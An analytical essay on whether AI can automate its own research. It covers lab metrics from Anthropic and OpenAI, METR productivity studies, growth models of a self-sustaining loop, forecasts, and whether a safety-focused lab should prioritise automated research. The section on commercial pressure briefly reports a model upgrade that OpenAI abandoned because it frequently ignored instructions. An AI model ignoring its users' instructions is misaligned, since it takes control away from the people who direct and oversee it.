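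OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a scheme from Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Output of every type grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the tokens. This fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities. Tokens are a poor measure of planning, though, because a decision to drop a project can take one sentence, while the project's code can take thousands of lines.

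Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development is meant to cover all the work, not just the code. It uses another scale from Epoch AI, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a person only prompts and supervises. Anthropic put less than 1% of its work at AL4 in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

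Anthropic drew on internal records such as Slack messages, and it notes that its own models made the ratings. Ghaffary adds in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that over 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time. These figures don't mean that Anthropic's researchers saved a quarter of their time, because they still have to supervise the AI, and it probably took over the easier tasks first.

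### How good the work is

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Anthropic warns that the figure of 52 is not a real-world speed-up, because the result depends on how much waste the starting code contains. In the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had been removing waste for two years, Opus 4.8 achieved an improvement of only about 1.5%. Anthropic's test is better evidence that models have improved quickly at this kind of task than that they would make a frontier training run much faster.

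Anthropic also tested research judgement. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the tested model or the researcher had chosen the better next step. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

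These were moments when the person had chosen badly. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the person's next step was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If a researcher's day had equal numbers of both kinds of moment, a model with those two scores would win about 42% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is still interesting because it compares models on the same moments, but it doesn't show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff.

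Both companies also report that agents succeed more often at the tasks researchers give them, with AI systems again judging the results. On the most open-ended tasks, Anthropic's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. The two companies' success rates can't be compared, because Anthropic counts a session as a success only if Claude needed no corrections, while OpenAI also counts tasks where a person stepped in. At OpenAI, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

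### How much faster people work

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so it left out extra work that AI makes possible. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

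There are good reasons to distrust such estimates. In a trial of early-2025 tools, METR found that AI made experienced open-source developers slower. In another experiment in late 2025, METR estimated an overall speed-up of 6%, while the developers reported much higher figures. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the context.

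But in the second experiment, some developers were less likely to finish a task if METR had assigned it to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. One developer from the original study was torn about taking part again because "I really like using AI!" If developers avoided the tasks that were most tedious without AI, the experiment probably missed some of AI's benefit. Other developers had trouble reporting their hours because they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR (2026) considers the result "likely a bad proxy" for the real effect. Both experiments also tested tools that are now out of date.

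The evidence on more recent tools comes mainly from surveys. METR (2026) asked technical workers how AI had changed the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the question. The median reported increase in speed was larger, at three times. People can work three times as fast without tripling the value of what they do, because some of the tasks that AI speeds up don't matter much. When asked about value at different dates, respondents gave 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

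METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey. METR suspects that they had its earlier findings in mind. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had also criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey when assessing the risks from Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR doubted that people could give well-calibrated answers, and it thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

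### Whether the labs themselves move faster

AI speeds up a lab less than it speeds up individual staff if work piles up at another stage. At Anthropic, engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. The company has responded with an automated reviewer which, according to a retrospective test, would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

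OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. This better reflects the whole organisation, but OpenAI points out that it also had far more compute. It expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than its measures of activity. Some smaller signs of progress are harder to explain by extra compute. For example, several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, and one has stopped because agents now do so much of the troubleshooting.

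The simplest sign of acceleration would be models that improve faster. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that, according to Epoch AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen faster since early 2024. But Anthropic didn't release its coding agent until February 2025, so agents can't have started that trend. The index hasn't clearly sped up again since then. By Epoch AI's figures, the best model scored 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year, compared with roughly 15 in the period before.

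Anthropic's own models seem to show a sharper change. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the safety report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic found its models' scores rising faster in spring 2026 but attributed the acceleration to human research. In September, the company still found no sustained doubling of its pace. METR's figure of 1.9, from a month later, is just short of a doubling, so the two findings may hardly differ. Globaia, a website that presents METR's data, says METR's result concerns well-specified tasks, the kind agents do best.

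One company can speed up while the industry's best score rises at a steady rate, for example if the company is catching up with a rival. Software progress could also have sped up despite the steady rise, if training compute has recently grown as little as Ho believes.

These scores also lag, because a model's score reflects the research that went into building it. If Mythos Preview made Anthropic's researchers much faster, the effect would show up months later in its successors' scores. Todd also suggests watching the price of compute, which might rise if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips. He thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

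### How strong the loop would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues use figures like these to estimate whether the loop could already sustain itself. Their condition, in simplified notation, is:

r × ε × 6.5 > 1

Here r is the returns to research effort, and ε (epsilon) is the proportional increase in a lab's research effort when its best model gains one ECI point. The 6.5 converts gains in algorithmic efficiency into ECI points. In data on past models, ten times the training compute went with about 15 more points, or about 0.065 points for each 1% of extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in compute.

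They use r = 1 because their sources suggest that algorithmic efficiency, research staff and compute had all roughly tripled each year. The condition then becomes ε > 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each ECI point.

For example, a new model might score one point higher than the last and raise the lab's research effort by 15%. With r at 1, the extra effort eventually makes the algorithms about 15% more efficient, which is worth about one more point. That point raises research effort again, and progress can continue without more staff or chips. If ε is lower, each round adds less than the one before. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for progress to sustain itself this way, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

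Cunningham and colleagues then compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave little or no uplift then and use the fourfold uplift from Anthropic's poll as the current value. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point. They think fourfold is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop has not been strong enough to sustain itself. The figures also don't quite match, because the fourfold uplift is for Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

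A loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster. At 9%, each point from new chips or staff leads to about 0.6 of a point through the loop, then another third of a point, and so on. These rounds add more than one point in total. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled is therefore compatible with a loop that would fade without new chips.

### Whether 9% is the right figure

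By this calculation, the loop would need to strengthen by a factor of less than two. Naam thinks it would need to strengthen by a factor of five to ten. On the same scale, ignoring any differences in method, his estimate would put ε at only 1.5% to 3%.

Three rough calculations suggest that Naam may be closer:

- The fourfold figure is about people, but ε is about the whole lab. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the lab gains less, since labour is only part of research. If labour counts for a third of research effort and the stock of chips is fixed, a fourfold gain for the staff raises the lab's effort by a factor of 1.6, or about 3% per point.
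- In METR's survey, reported uplift rose from 1.3 to 2 in a year when the best ECI score rose by about 15 points. That is also about 3% per point, even if the whole lab gained as much as its staff.
- Cunningham and colleagues show that ε can also be worked out from a lab's budget, if the lab spends its money sensibly. It equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by the value of a better model relative to more copies of the old one. Estimates from 2023 put this second number at 0.15 to 0.3 per ECI point. With the higher value, a lab would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. With the lower value, it would have to spend practically all of it. Nobody outside the labs knows the real share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low.

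The strongest evidence on the other side is that ε may be rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the recent value could be much higher than the average over 16 points. Anthropic staff who used the company's strongest internal model later gave METR an estimate of 12 times, compared with four in the March poll. If the newer model scored no more than about seven points higher than Mythos Preview, those two estimates imply an ε above 15% between the two models. But they are self-reports from different groups of people, and they again describe individuals rather than the lab.

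### How easily the threshold moves

The threshold is no more certain than the 9%. The table shows how it changes across Ho's range for annual gains in algorithmic efficiency, for which his central estimate is tenfold. Only the second row comes from Cunningham and colleagues, and the others are calculated with their formula.

| Algorithmic efficiency, growth per year | Research effort, growth per year | r | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
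|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 0.63 | 24% |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.10 | 7% |
| 50-fold | 3-fold | 3.56 | 4% |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 1.00 | 15% |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year and effort only threefold, the threshold is about 7%. The claimed 9% would exceed that, so the loop would already be sustaining itself. One disputed input can therefore reverse the answer. But research effort has probably been growing faster than threefold a year since agents arrived. If it also grows tenfold, the threshold returns to 15%.

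The 6.5 figure is also uncertain. If many algorithmic gains appear only at larger scale, as Gundlach's team found, better algorithms add fewer points in a lab with a fixed stock of chips, and the threshold is higher.

An ε of 3% is below the required threshold in every row of the table, while 9% exceeds it in two rows. The argument therefore depends mostly on how much a better model helps a whole lab, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence on that.

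### What the labs would have to publish

Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would help. The most important items are in this table.

| What labs could publish | What outsiders have now | What it would help estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | Uncertain estimates | Growth in algorithmic efficiency |
| Gains in efficiency at several model sizes | Studies that disagree about the effect of scale | The 6.5 |
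| Research staff by role and seniority | Total headcount, including people who do no research | Growth in research effort |
| Spending on experiments, by area and over time | Rough shares of compute for a few companies | Growth in research effort |
| Spending on running AI researchers | No data | Growth in research effort, and ε |
| The share of technical advances that AI produced | Scattered examples | ε |
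| Trials of how much a better model speeds up research | Staff surveys | ε |

OpenAI has published part of the fifth item. Its median researcher uses more than $600 worth of tokens a day at customer prices, and the heaviest-using 10% each use more than $7,000 worth. To estimate ε, outsiders would also need to know the total cost to OpenAI of its researchers' token use and the size of its total research budget.

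The trials would be especially useful. METR's second experiment ran into trouble because developers didn't want to work without AI, but a lab could randomly give some teams the newest model and others the one before it. Nobody would have to give up AI, and the comparison would measure how much an extra ECI point speeds up research. The lab would need many teams or a long trial to detect a difference of 15%, because research output varies so much. It would also have to measure finished research rather than lines of code, because teams with the newer model would probably write more code even if their research went no faster.

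Anthropic plans to update its automation index regularly and to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own employees have. OpenAI has promised further reports and says the law should require companies to track their progress publicly. But Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, so evaluators with access may still be unable to publish everything they write.

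## How fast the process could go, and whether it would reach superintelligence

If the loop sustains itself, its speed depends on how much better each AI system is than the last and on how long each one takes to build (the generation time). Most models of the loop combine the two into a single doubling time. Ord separates them and finds that the most extreme kind of growth depends almost entirely on the generation time.

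### Faster than exponential, but still finite

If an AI's capability doubles every six months, it grows fourfold in a year and 16-fold in two. This growth is exponential because each doubling takes the same time. If each doubling takes less time than the last, growth is faster than exponential. In the standard growth model, all such growth reaches infinity on a particular date, which is why infinitely many doublings fit into 19 months in Chan and colleagues' example.

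Ord shows that this follows from the form of the equation, which raises capability to a fixed power. He suggests a plausible alternative in which AI researchers learn a little from each other, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their total number. Growth would still be faster than exponential, but it would never reach infinity.

The standard model also treats progress as continuous, as if every discovery immediately made the AI researchers better. In practice, the AI researchers improve in steps, when a new model or tool is ready. Ord compares this to the feedback between a microphone and a speaker. The howl gets louder in steps because the sound has to travel back to the microphone each time, though it seems to rise smoothly. If the two are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second. In AI development, a step can last months.

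If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit into a year. Each generation adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite on every date, however large the improvements become. For capability to become infinite by some date, generation times would have to shrink toward zero. Suppose the first generation takes six months and each one after that takes half as long as the one before. These times add up to 12 months, so the lab would get through infinitely many generations in a year. Capability would then become infinite even if each generation added the same small amount.

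Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, used similar arithmetic in 1985. He imagined AI systems doing the research on faster computers, so that each doubling of computer speed would take half as long as the one before. If the first doubling took two years, infinitely many doublings would take four years.

Generation times also have to shrink quickly enough for their total to stay finite. If each generation takes six months divided by its number (6, 3, 2, 1.5, 1.2 months and so on), the times approach zero, but their total grows without limit. The first hundred generations would take about 31 months.

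The table compares four hypothetical labs, each starting with a capability of 1.

| Generation time | Gain in each generation | Capability after one year | Capability after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 6 months | 2-fold | 4 | 16 |
| Always 6 months | 2-fold, 4-fold, 16-fold, 256-fold | 8 | 32,768 |
| 6, 3, 1.5 months, then 1 month each | 2-fold | 16 | 65,536 |
| 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, with no minimum | 2-fold | Infinite | Infinite |

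Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, as the last row requires. He finds something like the third row quite plausible. In that case, growth accelerates while the generation time falls, then becomes exponential again at a much faster rate.

None of this makes the loop safe. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further speedup, the lab would still make a decade's worth of progress every year. His result matters more for forecasting. If a lab's capabilities grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the standard model would suggest they were heading for infinity, but they could keep growing in that pattern indefinitely and remain finite. A short stretch of data also can't confirm or rule out an explosion, because later growth may follow a different pattern. An r above 1 today is therefore only limited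 evidence that an explosion is under way. Ord suggests requiring labs to report their generation times.

### Waiting for the next model

Chan and colleagues' ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but a large training run takes three months or more. Several doublings could still happen during one run, but the AI researchers wouldn't get the full benefit until the new model was ready.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is a rough research note on how much retraining would slow acceleration. It starts by estimating that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. (In Chan and colleagues' example, it is about 2.6.) To double the pace of the whole cycle, the lab must also halve its training time. It can use one doubling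 of efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. The pace then doubles after six software doublings rather than five, so acceleration takes only about 20% longer.

Retraining matters more in extreme scenarios. If the pace of progress would otherwise double with every software doubling, retraining means that it takes two software doublings to double the pace. The calculation also assumes labs can keep shortening their training runs. Seven halvings would cut a 100-day run to less than a day, and the lab would have to spread the work across its chips well enough to finish in that time.

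Forethought also built simple spreadsheet models, which give much longer delays. Forethought assumes that a lab automates its research suddenly, while its training runs are still long, and that software is already improving about ten times as fast as today. The table shows how long the models take to reach infinity, which stands in for whatever limit the process would actually hit.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
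|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have already shortened to a month or less, or labs find large gains that need no retraining. Even the slowest row is based on faster acceleration than Forethought's best guess of five doublings. Forethought's models also make the generous assumption that the lab can keep adding to one training run. In Erdil's version, each new AI system is trained from scratch.

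Some improvements need no new training run. A lab can give its agents better prompts and tools, make the model cheaper to run, or perhaps fine-tune it. AIDE², for example, tried a new version of its agent's code about every two hours. But Ord expects such short loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model inside them stays the same, which may be why the AIDE² runs levelled off. Quick gains could fill the months between training runs, but they probably couldn't replace those training runs for long.

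### How much progress, and where it would stop

Davidson and Houlden used their model to estimate the size of a software intelligence explosion. Assuming that AI has already automated AI research, they think there is about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same time. These are years at the recent pace of progress, which reflects both more chips and better software. METR (2025) describes three years of progress as the distance from before ChatGPT to GPT-5.

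These estimates depend on how far software can improve before it hits a limit, which is the least certain part. Davidson interviewed people about how much more efficient than a human brain software could become, and he calls the results especially speculative. He accepts that the range should probably be much wider, which would make a very dramatic explosion more likely. A wider range should also make it more likely that progress stops early.

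At most, the process could reach the limit of intelligence itself. Ord notes that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. Progress could also stop much earlier, at the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or because the lab lacks the right training data. He criticises discussions that assume an intelligence explosion would end with perfect rationality. Explosions that start from different systems might end at different levels.

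Progress might also come in bursts, which Cunningham and colleagues call "growth spurts". Suppose an AI system improves a kernel, the low-level code that carries out one step of a model's computation on a chip. If the kernel is 50% efficient, its efficiency can at most double, so the gains would soon end. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may keep improving.

A spurt can also end because AI improves one part of the process and not another. Suppose two steps each make up half the cost of training, and AI makes one a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls to 50.5% of what it was, so training becomes about twice as efficient. Making that step free would add almost nothing. The lab might meet every condition for self-sustaining acceleration while the gains last, but it would stop meeting them once the other step made up most of the cost.

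Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making models run faster, and least where they take many, such as designing new architectures. The experiments on agents fit this pattern so far. A sudden speed-up at a lab would therefore be stronger evidence of a long explosion if it came from new architectures than from faster kernels.

If a software explosion stalled, AI progress could still continue more slowly through the wider economy. Better models bring in more money, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues find that this loop could in principle accelerate even without better algorithms, though they expect it to be slower than the software loop. Labs currently fund more of their spending from investment than from revenue, so the loop also depends on investors staying confident.

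### From a superhuman researcher to superintelligence

Even an enormous explosion in these models wouldn't necessarily produce superintelligence, because they mostly describe more researchers rather than smarter ones. A billion copies of a good researcher could achieve a lot, but they might all be bad at the same things.

Ord explains that a measure of progress can easily mislead. METR's "time horizon" gives the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. If a model stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in METR's test, its time horizon would become infinite, even though its success rate would only have risen to 100%. The model might still be unable to learn on the job or from only a few examples. Even unlimited computing power might not fix this, because much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can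 check. Without such checks, performance may level off.

Cunningham and colleagues work out when an acceleration in the narrow capabilities used in AI research would spread to broad ones. Faster algorithmic progress accelerates broad capabilities only if enough of each gain carries over. Suppose every 1% improvement in algorithms raises the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by 0.2%, so that the loop is accelerating. If each improvement also weakens the carry-over to broad capabilities by 0.3%, the growth rate of those capabilities falls by about 0.1%. AI research would then keep getting faster while progress in a field such as medicine slowed.

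They don't expect the division to be this sharp. Much of mathematics and programming is also easy to check, so those fields would probably advance along with AI research, and some of the gains could eventually spread to fields where work is harder to check.

To reach superintelligence, a superhuman AI researcher would have to build systems that learn other kinds of work too. One objection is that this would require millions of recorded examples of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* replies to arguments of this kind that better software means getting the same capabilities from less data as well as less compute. If so, a lot depends on whether automated researchers can make AI learn as efficiently as people, who can learn a new job without seeing a million examples. If they could, a lab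 could turn a superhuman researcher into a much broader system fairly quickly. But a loop could make training cheaper for a long time without reaching that efficiency, particularly if its automatic tests reward only programming and mathematics.

A second difficulty is that people can't supply examples of superhuman work. Forethought accepts that once AI surpassed human ability, it would have to create better data than any that exists, and that this would slow an explosion. It doesn't expect the explosion to stop, because reinforcement learning can already produce data of superhuman quality. This is a good reply for Go or mathematics but less convincing for medicine, where finding out whether a treatment works can take years. An AI could reduce the number of trials by predicting their results better, but it would still need some trials to check its predictions.

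The step from superhuman researcher to superintelligence could take months if skills transfer well between fields, or much longer if each field needs its own slow experiments. The growth models can't predict which, because they have no measure of how well skills transfer.

### What forecasters expect, and by when

In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) puts the chance of "no-human-involved" AI research by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. By this he means a system that could plausibly build its own successor without human help. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, he also gives 30% by 2027 and relies mainly on benchmark trends. Clark calls it a "reluctant view" because the implications are so large. His 60% is for full automation, so someone could accept it and still expect the loop to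 stall before reaching superintelligence.

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey on how likely AI progress is to accelerate. They asked eight experts with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress, and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records on general forecasting questions. The main question was whether some two-year period before 2029 would see as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024, measured by effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. The two years had to begin before 2027 to count, so the forecasts don't cover a later speed-up.

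Survey respondents also said how their forecasts would change if AI reached certain milestones. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18%, while the experts' would barely change, to 20.5%. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the survey would think a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical. The first milestone was still some way off in mid-2026, judging by the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote.

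The groups disagreed much more about what would follow. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption in one year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when told to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI would have reached general human-level ability. The superforecasters were split on that, and expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether faster AI research would lead to broad capabilities and real-world change.

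METR considers the results only suggestive because the survey had so few participants. They are also somewhat dated, since METR's later work at Anthropic found a speed-up that began in October 2025, after the survey.

Clark gives a 60% chance that AI automates its own research by the end of 2028, and Davidson and Houlden give a 60% chance that full automation would be followed by more than three years of progress in under a year. If Clark's event counts as full automation and the two estimates are independent, the chance of both is 36%. That is higher than the survey experts' 20%, though it allows about a year longer. Ho, who expects compute to run short, is more cautious. He gives a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold software improvement in the year after full automation. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, as Cunningham and colleagues report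 from older studies, such an improvement equals a little over four years of ordinary progress. Davidson and Houlden give 60% to three years and 20% to ten, so they would presumably give a jump of that size a probability well above 15%.

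## The case for making automated research a lab's first goal

A lab that accepted all of these forecasts would still have to decide what to do about them. One option is to put most of its researchers and chips into automating AI research and leave products to other companies. For a lab that puts safety first, the argument for doing this has five premises:

- Better research methods compound, because each improvement helps to produce the next. New product features mostly don't.
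- Somebody will close the loop anyway, so a careful lab should do it before a careless one does.
- A lab that is ahead can spend some of its lead on safety.
- A lab without products is free of commercial pressure.
- People would get the benefits of very capable AI sooner.

The two best-known examples each follow about half of this plan. Safe Superintelligence sells nothing, and OpenAI has set a date for automating its own research.

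### Safe Superintelligence and the "straight shot"

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In their founding statement, they call SSI the first "straight-shot" lab, with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They plan to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, but they don't explain how they would know that it was. They expect the lack of product cycles to protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. SSI said it would release no products until it had superintelligence, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*.

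Sutskever has since become less certain. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview from November 2025, Patel asked him whether SSI still planned a straight shot, and he answered "Maybe". He still liked staying out of day-to-day competition, but said the plan might change if superintelligence turned out to be a long way off. He also thought it valuable for the world to see powerful AI, because most people, including most who work on AI, find it very hard to imagine future systems from an essay. Over the previous year he had come to put more weight on releasing AI "incrementally and in advance", which he said might affect SSI's plans.

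He also told Patel that even a straight shot would involve gradual release. He imagines the first superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows very little and learns programming or medicine on the job. If so, the lab couldn't finish the system in isolation, because much of its learning would happen after release.

Sutskever doesn't think self-improving AI is the best thing to build. He said the industry had been "locked into" that idea because there are more companies than ideas. He would prefer an AI that is robustly aligned to care about sentient life and would like some cap on the power of the strongest systems, though he isn't sure how to impose one. So although SSI leaves products aside, it is a poor example of a lab that puts the closed loop first.

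SSI's public description of itself hasn't changed. NVIDIA (2026), announcing an investment in SSI eight months after the interview, still called it a straight-shot lab with one product. According to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), SSI had about 50 employees by November 2026 and had released no model, product or paper. A rumoured launch in August didn't happen. FutureSearch estimates a 42% chance that SSI will show the public nothing before the end of 2028.

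### OpenAI's target for 2028

The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave two targets on a livestream: AI systems capable of intern-level research by September 2026, and of more advanced research by March 2028. OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it met the first target on time with a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) describes the second target as a system that could set its own research questions.

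That leaves 18 months for agents to progress from doing assigned tasks to choosing good questions, the skill at which they have done worst in published experiments. OpenAI says the automated researcher would work on both deep learning and alignment under human supervision. If people actually supervise it, the loop would be very fast but not closed. OpenAI has also continued to make products while pursuing this goal.

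Other companies have made automated research their main business. Recursive Superintelligence was founded for this purpose, and Sakana AI, which built the AI Scientist, works on the same problem.

The statements SSI and OpenAI have published are company policy, written partly to attract staff and investors. They are weaker evidence for the general claim that a safety-focused lab *ought* to work this way, so the premises have to be judged on their merits.

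### Whether research beats products

The first premise is true, but the size of the effect depends on how strong the loop is. Suppose moving some engineers from products to research gives a lab's best model one extra ECI point. If each point raises research effort by 9%, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues think is probably too high, that gain eventually grows to about 2.4 points. At 3%, it grows to only about 1.2. A lab therefore has good reason to put research first if it expects the loop to become much stronger. If the loop stays weak, the extra gain is modest. Product work can also compound, because the income buys chips.

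Sutskever has doubts about one common version of the premise, in which a lab runs a million copies of its best researcher. When Patel asked what copies of Sutskever would add, Sutskever said he expected diminishing returns, because a lab wants people who think differently from each other.

Sutskever made a better argument about resources. SSI had then raised $3 billion, much less than its rivals. But he pointed out that the rivals use a lot of their compute to serve customers and must also pay salespeople, as well as engineers and researchers who work on product features, so their research budgets are closer to SSI's than the totals suggest. Patel replied that by public estimates, companies like OpenAI spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI's total funding. Sutskever answered that such companies spread their compute over many more projects.

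He may be right that a focused lab wastes less, but the gap in research compute is very large. FutureSearch puts SSI's total funding at about $8 billion after Nvidia's investment. Bloomberg reported that investment as $5 billion, though eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever's SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) notes that the companies didn't disclose the terms. If SSI spent all $8 billion on chips in a single year, leaving nothing for the next, it would match OpenAI's research compute only if OpenAI used 84% of its $50 billion compute budget for other things.

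Sutskever's other reply is that new ideas don't need the biggest computers. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom, ran on two graphics chips, and by his account no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. But when Patel objected that people came to rely on the transformer only after testing it with more and more compute, Sutskever agreed. He later justified the Nvidia deal by saying that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". So a small lab might well find the right idea, but it would need a lot of chips to confirm that it works.

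A lab that already has customers would face a different choice. If it used 40% of its chips for research and 60% to serve customers, dropping the customers would give it 2.5 times as much research compute. This large gain would happen only once, and the lab would lose the income that paid for the chips.

### Whether the benefits would come sooner

If AI research went ten times faster, systems that would otherwise take ten years to develop would take one. Anyone who expects those systems to cure diseases has a strong reason to want them early, because people suffer and die from those diseases in the meantime. But any medicine an AI designed would still need clinical trials, so the benefits might come only slightly sooner.

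A lab with no products also withholds the benefits of everything it builds on the way. Suppose a straight-shot lab needed five years to build a system that a product company would reach in eight. People would get the final system three years earlier, but nothing from the lab for the first five years. This would matter a lot if every leading lab did it, but hardly at all if only one did, because other companies would supply useful AI in the meantime.

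### Whether a lab without products is free of pressure

AI labs face commercial pressure. JNS reports that after ChatGPT's success, OpenAI shifted from research towards products and revenue, which reportedly left Sutskever's team with fewer resources for studying safety. In late September 2026, OpenAI was in a price war with Anthropic while dealing with a series of safety failures, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. Chief executive Sam Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public that year because he wanted to focus on the mission without "all of the challenges of being a newly public company". He evidently thinks public shareholders would make that harder.

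But in the same week, OpenAI abandoned an upgrade to its flagship model because the upgrade frequently ignored instructions. This is some evidence that a company with products can, at least sometimes, resist the pressure to release them.

SSI has no customers, but it may be under pressure from its investors. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported in August 2026 that some of them were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. This is weak evidence, since Globes didn't name a source and the same article repeated the rumour of an August launch. Such pressure would make sense, though. Investors valued SSI at $32 billion in 2025, and a company with no sales can pay for its next computer only by persuading funders that its research is going well. The easiest way to do that is to show them a more capable system.

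Money from a donor who expected nothing back would avoid this problem, but few donors could cover a frontier lab's costs. So a lab that gives up products probably swaps many customers for a few large backers. That could still be an improvement, because patient backers don't demand a release every few months. But it also gives the public less information. Nobody outside SSI and its backers can check whether its safety work is ahead of its capabilities.

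### What a lead can buy

Suppose a careful lab automates its research three months before its nearest rival, and automation makes research ten times faster. By the time the rival automates too, the careful lab could have made progress that would take 30 months at today's pace. The lab could use some of this lead for safety work, but each month it stops to check its systems, it gives up ten months of progress at today's pace, and after three months of checking it has no lead left.

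People sometimes confuse a lead in time with a lead in capability. Automation turns a three-month lead into a much bigger gap in capability, but the rival is still only three months behind.

In the table, the careful lab stops for a safety check after every 12 months' worth of progress at today's pace. Its rival works at the same speed but starts three months behind and never stops.

| Pace of research | Length of each check | Checks before the rival catches up | Time before the rival catches up |
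|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1 month | 3 | 39 months |
| 10 times today's | 1 month | 3 | 6.6 months |
| 10 times today's | 3 days | 30 | 39 months |

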